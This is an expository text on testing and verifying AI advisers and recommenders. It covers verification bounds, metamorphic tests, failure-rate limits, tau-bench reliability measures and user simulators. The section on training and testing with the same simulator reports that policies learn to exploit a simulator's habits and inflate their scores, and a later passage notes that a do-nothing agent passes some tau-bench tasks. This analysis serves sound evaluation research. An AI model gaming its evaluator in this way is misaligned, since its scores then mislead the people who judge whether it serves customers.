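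### What neural-network verification can prove

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that every input in a set *X* leads to an output in a set *Y*. It can cover infinitely many inputs without trying them one by one. For example, take a tiny network that receives a number *x* between 0 and 1 and computes

*y* = *x* − max(0, *x* − 0.5).

The verifier must prove that *y* is never negative. The max term lies between 0 and 0.5, so a first estimate puts *y* between −0.5 and 1, which is too loose to prove this. The verifier then splits the inputs at 0.5 into two cases. Below 0.5, the max term is 0 and *y* equals *x*, which is not negative. Above it, *x* is at least 0.5 and the max term is at most 0.5, so *y* is not negative. A network with *n* such units may need up to 2ⁿ cases, and much of the research goes into tighter estimates that make most splits unnecessary.

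Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far these tools have come. The best one settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up was written mostly by Claude in two months, under the direction of two researchers, so further progress may be quick. These are some of the networks and properties in the competition:

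| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter for chatbots | 4,000 | The class stays the same throughout a region around a sentence |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice meets set conditions for given ranges of five inputs |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
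| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change slightly |

The difficulty of certifying a network depends on its operations as well as its size. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain more complicated operations than simple classifiers. The vision problems therefore use transformers with few layers and with one standard component replaced by an easier one.

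The sentence filter is the closest of these to a conversational recommender. One version recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model converts each sentence into numbers, and the small filter classifies them in a space of 30 dimensions. The researchers generate misspelt and reworded versions of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains them all, and try to prove that the filter gives the right class everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new wording may fall outside the box.

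Full-sized language models need a different approach. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that a model's reply to one prompt passes a given check. It explores possible replies token by token, starting with the most likely. If it has found replies with a total probability of 90% that pass and 4% that fail, the chance of passing must be between 90% and 96%. These limits are proven rather than estimated from samples, and the method works on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

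The camera shop could use this method to calculate a limit on the chance that a model answers the snorkeller's first message with a camera that doesn't exist. Each rewording of the request, and each later turn, would need its own calculation. Wadhwa and colleagues cover many prompts by drawing a sample of them, which makes the guarantee statistical. They also note that properties such as harmfulness have no complete formal specification, so each result depends on the chosen check. Each result also applies to only one set of weights and one way of sampling outputs, so retraining the model would require a new calculation.

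Verification cannot prove that a model's advice suits a particular user. Suppose two clients send a bank's automated adviser the same messages, but only one of them is about to buy a house. The model is equally likely to recommend a long-term fund to both, although the fund may suit only one. A proof about how the model turns inputs into outputs cannot distinguish between the clients, because their messages are the same. The bank could verify that the adviser always asks about large planned purchases, which would be useful, but whether the advice suited the client would still depend on the client's answer.

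According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, no current method for verifying agents has all five desirable qualities: never approving a violation, settling every case, working at full scale, capturing what the requirements mean, and leaving the agent useful.

### Is the comparison with hand-built systems fair?

A certificate for a hand-built adviser covers only its rules, which may themselves be wrong, but the certificate's scope is known. The bank can say which properties it covers and, after changing a rule, work out which results to check again.

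Many hand-built systems also use learned components to understand language. Orange's did, because it began by asking callers an open question about why they were calling. Its guarantee therefore covered only what the system recorded. But when it asked callers to confirm an appointment, the language component could return only "yes", "no", "repeat" or "not understood", and each led to a step that someone had designed. A misheard "no" could produce an unwanted appointment, but it couldn't make the system invent a refund policy. A learned component with a few possible outputs can be wrong as often as one with unrestricted outputs, but its designers can list what will happen when it is wrong.

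A harder objection to answer is that nobody certifies a human financial adviser by examining their brain. Firms rely on training, supervision and records, and accept that advisers make mistakes. The human experts in the ShoppingComp tests missed nearly a third of the customers' requirements. So it would be unreasonable to reject a learned system merely because nobody can inspect its policy.

Human track records are a reasonable precedent for judging learned systems by results, but a model's record is valid for a shorter time and its mistakes can spread further. An adviser who did well last year is largely the same person this year, whereas an updated model may not behave like its predecessor. An adviser's misunderstanding affects that adviser's own clients, while a fault in one model can reach all of a bank's clients on the same day. A supervisor can also tell an adviser to stop recommending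 a certain fund without much risk of changing how they discuss pensions, but the same correction to a model could change its other advice.

### A low failure rate and a bounded one

Let *p* be the true share of dialogues in which an adviser breaches a stated requirement. The value of *p* can be low without anyone knowing it, whereas a bound on *p* guarantees that it doesn't exceed some figure.

Suppose a learned adviser has a *p* of 0.1% but no proven upper limit, while a hand-built one has a *p* of 3% and a proven limit of 5%. Customers would be better off with the learned adviser, but a bank choosing between them before launch doesn't know either value of *p* and can rely only on the 5% limit. For film suggestions, good test results might be enough without a proven limit. Under the European suitability duty, even the 5% limit is too high.

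## Behavioural tests and how much a passed test shows

A bank that cannot certify its learned adviser by inspecting the model can still run it many times and count the failures. It needs test dialogues and a way to mark each reply right or wrong, even where several replies would be acceptable. Software testers call the difficulty of marking outputs the oracle problem, an oracle being any means of determining the correct output for a given input. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes the problem as particularly severe for language models, whose outputs are open-ended and can differ between runs of the same prompt.

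When testers can't specify the correct reply to a message, they can check a weaker condition, either a property that every acceptable reply must have or a relation that must hold between the replies to two similar messages.

### One ability at a time

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software such as sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. The tester lists the abilities the software needs, such as coping with negation or typing errors, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

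| Kind of test | For a sentiment classifier | For the camera shop |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple inputs with known answers | "The food is not poor" must not come out as negative | "I don't need a zoom" must not produce the record "zoom: yes" |
| Invariance: a change that should make no difference | Replacing Cuba with Canada must not change the label | Misspelling "snorkelling" must not change the recommendation |
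| Directional expectation: a change with a known effect | Adding "You are lame" must not make the label more positive | Lowering the budget must not bring in a dearer camera |

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on commercial classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All three failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Swapping one place name for another changed Google's label in 21% of tweets. The research model BERT also failed simple negation tests, although it had correctly labelled 91.5% of the negated sentences in a standard test set. These models are long out of date, but a good average score can still hide a specific weakness.

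CheckList also makes tests quicker to write. A tester turns "I didn't love the food" into a template with blanks for the verb and noun, and software fills them with other words. In an experiment, 18 people had two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Those given the list of abilities and the templates wrote an average of 13.5 tests each and found 6.2 bugs worth fixing, compared with 5.8 tests and 2.2 bugs for those given neither.

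RecList applies behavioural testing to recommenders. Chia, Tagliabue and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond NDCG*, tested it on data from a sportswear shop. They measured hit rate, the share of cases in which a recommender's ten suggestions included the product the shopper went on to choose. Among the recommenders they compared, Google's service scored 19.9% and a simpler model 19.7%. But the simpler model did 40% better on rarely viewed products, while Google's did three times as well on the most viewed ones. A shop with many obscure products might prefer the simpler model.

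RecList also measures how bad a recommender's misses are. If someone would have chosen *When Harry Met Sally*, *You've Got Mail* is a more reasonable miss than *The Terminator*, though both lower the hit rate equally. Neither CheckList nor RecList was made for dialogues in which a customer adds and withdraws requirements over several turns.

### Three relations for the camera shop

CheckList's second and third kinds of test come from metamorphic testing. The tester runs the system on a source input, changes that input in a planned way to get a follow-up input, and runs the system again. The two outputs must satisfy a metamorphic relation, a condition that holds for any correct system. As Zheng and colleagues explain, a violation reveals a fault even if nobody knows the right output. *A Framework and Toolkit for Testing the Correctness of Recommendation Algorithms* (Michiels, Verachtert and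 colleagues) uses this technique to find programming errors in recommenders.

Write *f*(*m*) for the set of cameras that the adviser recommends after the message *m*. The shop could require three relations:

- If *m*′ is a paraphrase of *m*, then *f*(*m*′) = *f*(*m*). "It has to survive being underwater" must lead to the same camera as "it has to be waterproof".
- If *m*′ lists the requirements of *m* in a different order, then again *f*(*m*′) = *f*(*m*).
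- If the customer adds a requirement *r*, every camera in *f*(*m* + *r*) must meet *r*.

The first two are too strict for some messages. Four cameras fit a customer who has asked only for a waterproof one, so an adviser can name a different one each time and still be correct. The tester can avoid this problem by using messages that specify all three features. There are eight possible sets of requirements, and each can be stated in six orders, which makes 48 messages. The six messages for each set must all produce the same camera.

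The third relation needs only the second reply and the shop's product data, but comparing the two replies can reveal more. If the adviser lists every camera that fits, and a customer who asked for a waterproof one then also asks for a zoom, the new list should contain only cameras from the old one. Any other camera on the list is an error, probably because the adviser has dropped the waterproof requirement. This stricter test doesn't work for a shop that shows only its ten best matches, because removing some cameras lets others move up into the list. *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models* (2024) gives a looser relation for an online shop, in which adding a filter should produce either fewer results or results that match the filter better.

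An adviser can satisfy the first two relations and still be useless. If it recommends the same camera to everybody, no paraphrase or reordering will change its answer, though it would violate the third relation as soon as a customer ruled out one of that camera's features. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes the same point about models that estimate what people would pay. Their answers can be perfectly consistent with each other and still differ from what a person wants.

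### What such tests have found

Rewording a request considerably changes what current models recommend. In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small open model Qwen3-8B a person's viewing or listening history and asked for recommendations. They then reworded only the instruction, for example from "use the viewing history below to recommend movies" to "choose movies". They scored the difference between the two lists from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), giving more weight to the top places. The average difference was 0.45 to 0.50 for films and 0.58 to 0.61 for music.

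Some of that may be ordinary randomness. Gan and Dong don't report how much the lists change when the same prompt is run twice. A different list also isn't necessarily a worse one, but when only one camera in the camera shop fits, two different recommendations can't both be right.

In *Metamorphic Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Recommender System*, Khirbat, Castells and colleagues (2024) first measured how much GPT-3.5's recommendations varied when the prompt stayed the same. They gave it a person's ratings of 20 films and asked it to recommend five more. Repeated lists shared 96% of their films. Doubling both the ratings and the scale, so that 2 out of 5 became 4 out of 10, reduced the overlap to 81%, even though the ratings carried the same information. Inserting stray spaces into words reduced it to 49%, though few customers type that way. GPT-3.5 is also an old model.

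The closest evidence on the effect of order comes from changing the order in which a language model receives the products it has to rank. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) shuffled the same 25 films or books 20 times and had three small open models rank each version. The models ranked without random sampling, so only the order could make a difference. Between two rankings of the same candidates, an average of 15% to 21% of item pairs changed order.

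One method for correcting this bias made the rankings more accurate but much less consistent. When Llama 3.2 3B ranked films, the method raised the share of lists with a relevant film in the top five from 55.6% to 59.2%. However, two rankings of the same films then put 44% of pairs in a different order, close to the 50% expected from random orders. A team that measured only accuracy would have counted this as an improvement.

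Recommenders can also fail when customers add requirements during a conversation. In *MACS*, Huang, Beygi and colleagues (2026) compared their own shopping assistant with GPT and Gemini models that worked from the same catalogue. Their assistant, which stores the customer's requirements and applies them as database filters, passed all the tests in which requirements accumulated over several turns, while the GPT version passed 60% and the Gemini version 40%. When a customer withdrew an earlier exclusion, as in "actually HP is fine", their assistant again passed every test, while the GPT version passed 20% and the Gemini version none. The researchers used only ten scenarios and designed them for the problem their system addresses, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

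Even their assistant would sometimes violate the shop's third relation, because when fewer than three products fit, it drops the least important optional specifications and tells the customer, much as ADVISOR SUITE did. A tester has to decide in advance whether a violation counts as a failure if the assistant tells the customer about it.

Tests can also alter the dialogue as a whole. *MORTAR* (Guo, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) shuffles, removes or repeats some of the rounds in 500 conversations in which someone asks questions about a short text. This can change what a question means. For example, "How old is he?" may refer to Alex in one order and Bob in another. The program therefore uses a language model to rewrite each question so that it stands alone, and requires the same answer only where the meaning is unchanged.

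GPT-5 answered 5.8% of the original questions wrongly. In the altered conversations, it violated a relation in 20.7% of turns. Two of the researchers checked 120 violations from the eight systems they tested and confirmed that 75.8% were real faults. The most common false alarms were correct answers that were longer than expected. If the same share of GPT-5's violations were real faults, it made them in about 16% of turns.

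The follow-up inputs can also be faulty. An older method that Guo and colleagues used for comparison was supposed to replace words with synonyms, but it turned "Who is in charge?" into "World-Health-Organisation is in charge?", so a system that answered the two differently would not be at fault.

### From a clean run to a limit

Suppose the camera adviser gets through *n* test dialogues without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the dialogues are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

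*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

With 300 clean dialogues, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. An adviser that failed in 1% of dialogues would produce 300 clean dialogues in a row only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), and a worse one would do so even less often. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean dialogues. At three minutes each, a human tester would need 1,500 hours, which is one reason developers use simulated customers.

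Failures raise the limit. One failure in 300 dialogues gives a limit of about 1.6%. The shop's three failures in 200 recorded dialogues give a limit of 3.8%, well above the measured failure rate of 1.5%.

All these figures assume independent dialogues. Suppose the shop generates its 300 dialogues from 30 templates, with ten variants of each. If the variants of a template always pass or fail together, the shop has only 30 separate results and its limit is about 10%. In general, *n* dialogues in groups of *m* are worth roughly

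*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. With *ρ* = 0.5, the shop's 300 dialogues are worth about 55, and the limit is 5.5%. A clean run gives no help in estimating *ρ*, because every result in it is the same. The shop would have to estimate the correlation from earlier tests that included failures.

Testing many versions also weakens the limit. If the shop tests 20 versions of its adviser, each with a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through 300 fresh dialogues without a failure. If the shop launches a version because it passed, that result doesn't justify quoting a limit of 1% with 95% confidence. The shop needs to test the version it chose on a new set of dialogues.

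Chosen test cases cause a different problem, because their failure rate isn't the rate in ordinary use. The overall rate is

*p* = Σ *wᵢ pᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the share of customers who write messages of type *i* and *pᵢ* is the adviser's failure rate on that type. If 2% of customers put a negation at the end of a sentence and the adviser fails nine in ten of them, this adds 1.8 percentage points. CheckList helps to find types with a high *pᵢ*, but the weights have to come from real customers.

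For the same reason, a clean result on chosen cases doesn't give an upper limit on the failure rate for all customers. Huang and colleagues' assistant respected every brand exclusion in a test of 140 requests. Even if all 140 had contained an exclusion and had come from a random sample of real shoppers, the limit would be 2.1%. The database filter that enforces the exclusions is much better evidence that the assistant will respect them than the count is. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly warn that passing their simple fairness tests rules out only unfairness severe enough to fail them.

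Customers also change after the tests. Suppose the shop's upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, and 5% of its customers later come from a group that the test dialogues didn't include, such as people writing in another language. In the worst case, the adviser fails all of them, and the overall limit rises to about 6%. The shop can lower this limit by testing the new group separately, once it knows the group exists.

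### Passing the same task every time

A limit on the average failure rate does not show whether the same request works every time. The benchmark tau-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures this for customer-service agents. *CAST* (2026) describes the benchmark's retail part, which has 115 tasks such as cancelling an order, returning a product or changing an address. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the shop's written rules and uses 15 tools to read or change a database of 1,000 orders. A program then compares the final database with the correct one and, for some tasks, checks the agent's replies for required words.

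The measure pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* attempts at one task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. An agent that succeeds in four trials out of five has a pass^1 of 80%, a pass^2 of 6/10 = 60% and a pass^5 of zero.

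An agent that is right 90% of the time on each independent attempt has a 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% chance of passing eight in a row (its pass^8). An agent that always succeeds at 90% of the tasks and always fails at the rest has the same first-attempt score, but its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is easier to manage, because its owner can find the tasks it fails and send them to a person.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports these results on the retail tasks:

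| Agent | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tool-calling agent | 60.5% | 36.4% | 26.1% |
| IRMA, which reformulates the input first | 58.3% | 42.6% | 37.4% |

If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the standard agent's pass^5 would have been 8%. Its actual score was higher because it passed some tasks reliably and failed others repeatedly. IRMA was slightly worse on a single attempt but clearly better over five, so a buyer would choose differently depending on the measure.

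The scores available from late 2026 are for open-weight models on Japanese versions of the benchmark, and they don't show how well the strongest closed models do in English. *J-tau* (2026) reports the average success rate over three trials of the retail tasks in two such versions, its own and the rival SEATau-ja:

| Model | *J-tau* | SEATau-ja |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.1% | 69.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.6% | 74.9% |
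| gpt-oss-120b | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 49.1% | 69.0% |

These are averages over single attempts. An agent that averages 85.1% could have a pass^8 as low as 28%, if it is equally likely to pass every task, or as high as 85.1%, if it always passes some tasks and always fails the rest.

Kimi-K3 scores 20 points lower on one version than on the other, and the best model on *J-tau* isn't the best on SEATau-ja. The two versions give the simulated customer different instructions, and the customer causes more failures in *J-tau*. Those failures can't fully explain the differences, since most of the models score higher on *J-tau*. A retail score describes an agent together with a particular simulated customer. A later variant, tau-trait, gives the simulated customers different personalities to test how well agents cope with them.

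*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers tau-bench well suited to measuring reliability, because its long dialogues let errors build up and its failures resemble real ones, such as giving wrong information and breaking shop rules. However, its scoring has faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that some tasks require no change to the database and no particular words in the reply. An agent that does nothing passes these tasks every time, so it scores 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks for any value of *k*. For the standard agent above, 6 points are a small part of its pass^1 but nearly a quarter of its pass^5.

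Other errors make agents look worse than they are. When *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* left out tasks with wrong reference answers or faulty customer instructions, the standard agent's pass^1 rose from 60.5% to 63.8% and its pass^5 from 26.1% to 28.6%. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar error in tau-squared-bench, a successor that researchers also use to evaluate programs that check an agent's work. In one task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly adds $402 and $306 to get $708, but the benchmark marks it wrong because the reference total of $1,628 includes the cancelled flights.

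## Testing with simulated users

Tau-bench uses a simulated customer because a recorded one can't react to what the agent does. Research on conversational recommenders has still mostly relied on recordings. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) criticises the usual test, in which a program scores each reply against the human recommender's and then continues with the recorded conversation. DeepCRS and KBRD were tested this way.

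Suppose that in one of the camera shop's recordings, a customer asks for something waterproof, a salesman suggests a model with a zoom, and she replies that she doesn't want to pay for a zoom. A new adviser program, tested on this recording, asks her about the zoom first. The question would have avoided a bad suggestion, but it gets no credit because the salesman didn't ask it. Her next recorded message still answers the salesman, so the test can't show what she would have told the program.

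The match rates reported for DeepCRS and KBRD use the usual score, Recall@N, where N is the number of choices the system gets. Bernard and Balog report that only one item counts as correct in more than 80% of cases in ReDial. If only one of the four waterproof cameras counted as correct, an adviser that picked among them at random would have a Recall@1 of 25%, even though none of its suggestions would contradict what the customer said. Researchers also report Recall@50, although few people want 50 suggestions in a chat, and Bernard and Balog found no clear justification for it.

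### One dialogue with two simulators

A user simulator replies to whatever the system does, so the dialogue can take a new course. *UserSimCRS v2* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) presents a toolkit with both main kinds of simulator. Each starts from a goal made up of constraints and requests. For the snorkeller, the constraints might be "waterproof: yes" and "zoom: yes", and the request the price.

An agenda-based simulator turns this goal into an agenda, a list of what the customer still has to say. Here, she has to state the waterproof requirement, state the zoom requirement and ask the price. One component translates the adviser's message into a move, such as "asks about waterproofing". An interaction model, which lists the moves that may follow each move, then determines the customer's reply, and a third component puts it into words.

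When the adviser asks whether the camera must be waterproof, the simulator looks up the answer in the goal, says yes and crosses off the entry. If the adviser asks about a viewfinder, which the goal doesn't mention, the simulator takes its answer from a separate store of preferences. If the adviser then recommends a waterproof camera without a zoom, the rules allow the simulator to accept or reject it, and the simulator rejects it because the goal includes a zoom. It accepts the next camera, which has one, asks the price and leaves. If the adviser had asked what fish the user hoped to see, no specific rule would have applied, so the simulator would have gone to the next sensible entry on the agenda or picked a move at random, weighted by what people did in past dialogues.

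An agenda-based simulator is in effect a hand-built system that plays the customer, and it has similar drawbacks to other hand-built systems. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) found in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* that even searching for a restaurant involved many corner cases.

A language-model simulator replaces the rules with a prompt that contains the task, the goal and the conversation so far. When the adviser asks about waterproofing, the simulated customer might say yes, she is going snorkelling in June, then add that she would also like a zoom and ask the price. That reveals her whole goal in one message. The simulator can easily handle small talk, such as a chat about fish. But when the adviser recommends the camera without a zoom, only the prompt prevents the simulator from politely accepting it. The toolkit also has a version that uses a second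 prompt to decide, before each message, whether the customer should continue the conversation.

According to *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), language-model simulators tend to accept most film suggestions whatever preferences they have stated, while real users reject nearly half. Simulators can also reject suggestions they should accept. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (2024) gives the example of a simulator that turned down a list of suitable films because the user had already seen one of them.

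### Nine recommenders and 467 real conversations

Bernard and Balog analysed CRSArena-Dial, a collection of 467 conversations between real people and nine film recommenders, to find out which automatic scores agree with users. The recommenders use five designs, including KBRD and UniCRS. Four of the designs appear twice, built once with ReDial and once with OpenDialKG, which are two other collections of conversations. Users reported whether they were satisfied or frustrated. The best system, a version of the ChatGPT-based ChatCRS, scored 0.523 for satisfaction, so it satisfied only about half its users. The worst, a version of KBRD, scored 0.017.

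Bernard and Balog compared rankings using Kendall's *τ*, which looks at every pair of systems and checks whether two rankings agree on which is better. Without ties,

*τ* = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

| Score | What it measures | *τ* with user satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | How often the first choice is the recorded item | 0.07 |
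| Success rate | Share of dialogues in which the user accepts a recommendation | 0.67 |
| Successful recommendation round ratio | Share of recommendation rounds that end in acceptance, averaged over dialogues | 0.32 |
| Reward per dialogue length | Accepted items divided by turns, averaged over dialogues | 0.78 |

A round starts with a recommendation and ends when the user accepts or rejects it. If the snorkeller rejects one camera, accepts the next and leaves after ten turns, her dialogue counts as a success, with a round ratio of 1/2 and 0.1 accepted items per turn.

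The Recall@1 values come from earlier tests and cover only eight of the systems, which form 28 pairs. A *τ* of 0.07 means that Recall@1 was higher for the system with the more satisfied users in 15 pairs and lower in the other 13, which is barely better than chance. Ranking by accepted items per turn gave the correct order for 32 of 36 pairs.

That score leads the plain success rate by only two pairs, so the difference could easily be chance. Both scores also depend on a language model to recognise acceptances, and in a sample that Bernard and Balog checked by hand, only 61% of the messages it labelled as acceptances were correct. The failure of Recall@1 is harder to dismiss, because it persisted when they kept only the four systems with the highest satisfaction.

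They then replaced the people with simulators, which held 200 conversations with each recommender, and ranked the systems by accepted items per turn. The language-model simulator's ranking had a *τ* of 0.366 with real users' satisfaction. It ordered 24 pairs of systems correctly and 11 incorrectly, with one tie. The agenda-based simulator's ranking had a *τ* of only 0.143, and that simulator could not complete its conversations with the best system. It gave its highest score, 0.298 accepted items per turn, to the version of KBRD that real people liked least, which had scored 0.004 with them.

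The language-model simulator's scores differed from the real ones by 0.015 on average, which is large given that the nine real scores average only about 0.018.

Bernard and Balog conclude that this simulator is a viable way to compare versions of the same system. They base this on the four designs that appear in two versions, and report that the simulator put the versions in the wrong order only for UniCRS. By their published scores, though, it also reversed the two versions of BARCOR, a design that uses one language model for both recommending and replying, so it ordered two of the four pairs correctly. Both mistakes involved differences of only 0.002, so the simulator may have been unable to distinguish those versions.

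The recommenders are all older than today's frontier models. KBRD dates from 2019 and ChatCRS from 2023. Both simulators ran on Mistral NeMo, a small open model. Stronger models might agree better with people, but confirming that would require a new test.

UserSimCRS v2, released in December 2025, shows how much the choice of simulator can matter. Bernard and Balog ran five film recommenders against three simulators, with 100 dialogues for each combination. In the runs based on data from IAI MovieBot, the agenda-based simulator ranked MovieBot itself, a rule-based recommender, last for user satisfaction, at 1.5 out of 5. The two-prompt language-model simulator ranked it first, at 2.5. The one-prompt version, which differs only in having no separate decision about when to stop, also ranked it last, at 1.7. The case study included no real users, so it doesn't show which simulator was right.

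### Simulators that reveal the answer

Bernard and Balog's simulators are given the kind of film to look for but not a specific title. An earlier method, iEvaLM, starts from a recorded conversation and gives the simulator the titles of the target films. Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024) found in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?* that these titles sometimes reached the recommender because they were already in the recorded conversation, and sometimes because the simulator stated them. In the camera shop, this is like a customer who has to be guided to the right camera but starts by asking for it by name.

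They recalculated the scores without the successes that followed a leak. They also built a simulator that knows only the target's attributes, such as its genre, until the recommender finds it. These are the Recall@1 values on ReDial:

| Recommender | iEvaLM | iEvaLM without leaked successes | Simulator that doesn't know the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.220 | 0.044 | 0.209 |
| UniCRS | 0.219 | 0.029 | 0.073 |
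| KBRD | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.027 |

The middle column probably overcorrects for leaks, because it removes leaked dialogues only if they succeeded, and the recommender might have found some of those films anyway. The last column is more useful for comparing systems. ChatGPT and UniCRS look equally good with iEvaLM, but ChatGPT scores almost three times as high as UniCRS with the simulator that doesn't know the title. Leaks therefore help some systems much more than others.

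Even when the title is hidden from the simulator, the recorded opening of the conversation can still contain titles. Most successes came in the first turn, before the simulator had said anything, so many of these "interactive" tests still only replayed recorded conversations.

### Training and testing on the same simulator

A policy trained with a simulator adapts to that simulator's habits. If the camera shop's simulated customer always accepts the third suggestion, the policy will learn to make two quick guesses and then a third. A test with the same customer will show a success rate of 100%. For a policy *π*, write

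*J*_sim(*π*) = *J*_people(*π*) + *e*(*π*),

where *J* is the average score and *e* is the simulator's error for that policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest *J*_sim, so it favours policies that serve people well and also policies for which *e* is large. A second test on the same simulator includes the same error.

Shi and colleagues measured this effect in restaurant search. They built six simulators, three that used agenda rules and three that learned from recorded dialogues, and trained one system with each. They tested every system on all six simulators and had 100 people try each one. People rated whether the system had solved their problem, with a partial solution counting as half.

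| Simulator used for training | Success with that simulator | Average success with all six | Problems solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, template wording | 97.5% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Agenda, wording retrieved from real dialogues | 90.0% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Agenda, generated wording | 95.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, template wording | 99.0% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned, retrieved wording | 93.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
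| Learned end to end | 77.0% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

The system that scored highest on the simulator it was trained with, at 99%, ranked fifth of six when tested with people. It succeeded only 23% to 36% of the time on the agenda-based simulators. The rank correlation (*τ*) with the human results was −0.2 for success on the training simulator and 0.73 for average success over all six simulators. Only six systems were compared, and several of the human scores are too close to separate, but scores on the training simulator clearly did not identify the better systems.

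Shi and colleagues trace the weakness to the learned simulators, which followed the most common paths in the recorded data and rarely asked whether anything else was on offer. The agenda rules explicitly included that question, so systems that used them had to answer it during training.

*Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) credits the practice of averaging over several simulators to a 2005 paper by Schatzmann and colleagues, who called it cross-model evaluation. It works less well if the simulators share a mistake. If they all accept the third suggestion, the average will not expose a policy that exploits this.

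A recommender doesn't always score highest with the simulated user it was trained with. In *SimRec*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to search a product catalogue, ask questions and recommend products. Qwen3.6-Plus played a customer who knew what they needed but not which product was the target. When Qwen also played the customer in the test, the final recommendation was a target product in 24.1% of cases. This rose to 26.4% with GLM-5.1 as the customer and fell with Kimi-K2.6. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the system with real users, so these figures don't measure how well it would work for real customers.

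### Checking simulators against people

Several groups tried to validate simulators in 2026. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) at Google collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes. About a fifth of the shopping tasks went to a deliberately bad adviser, which misread keywords and dwelt on irrelevant trivia. The team compared three simulators with these shoppers. One had only a prompt, one was also given three similar real conversations at each turn, and one was fine-tuned on the collected conversations.

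A classifier trained to tell simulated conversations from human ones was right 99% of the time. Even a simple program that used only single words and word pairs reached 92%. However, a simulator can sound artificial and still react sensibly. Meshi and colleagues therefore took the two simulators that used real data, gave them conversations with only the good adviser, and then had them talk to the bad one. Both showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as real shoppers had, and they matched people better than the prompted simulator did. This is useful for a shop that wants to test an adviser nobody has used yet.

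After each conversation, the shoppers also rated their satisfaction at each turn. A language model's ratings, based on the transcripts, agreed only weakly with the shoppers' ratings (*τ* = 0.165), and human readers' ratings agreed no better (0.155). The model's ratings agreed much more with the human readers' (0.579). Agreement with human readers is therefore poor evidence that an automatic judge measures customers' satisfaction accurately.

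Two other studies replaced the simulated customer in tau-bench with real people. Both cover customer service, where the customer has a fixed task, so their figures may not hold for recommendations. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people work through 165 tasks with the same agent that 31 simulators faced. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers gave more information at once, were more polite and complained less, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". When they rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct such habits, it resembled people less overall.

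In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate with simulated customers can be either lower or higher than its rate with people. They chose 18 retail tasks by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer in five attempts. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. Part of the first difference is probably a selection effect, since the agent failed some of those tasks five times by chance. Selection can't easily explain the second difference. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated success rate by subtracting a fixed amount.

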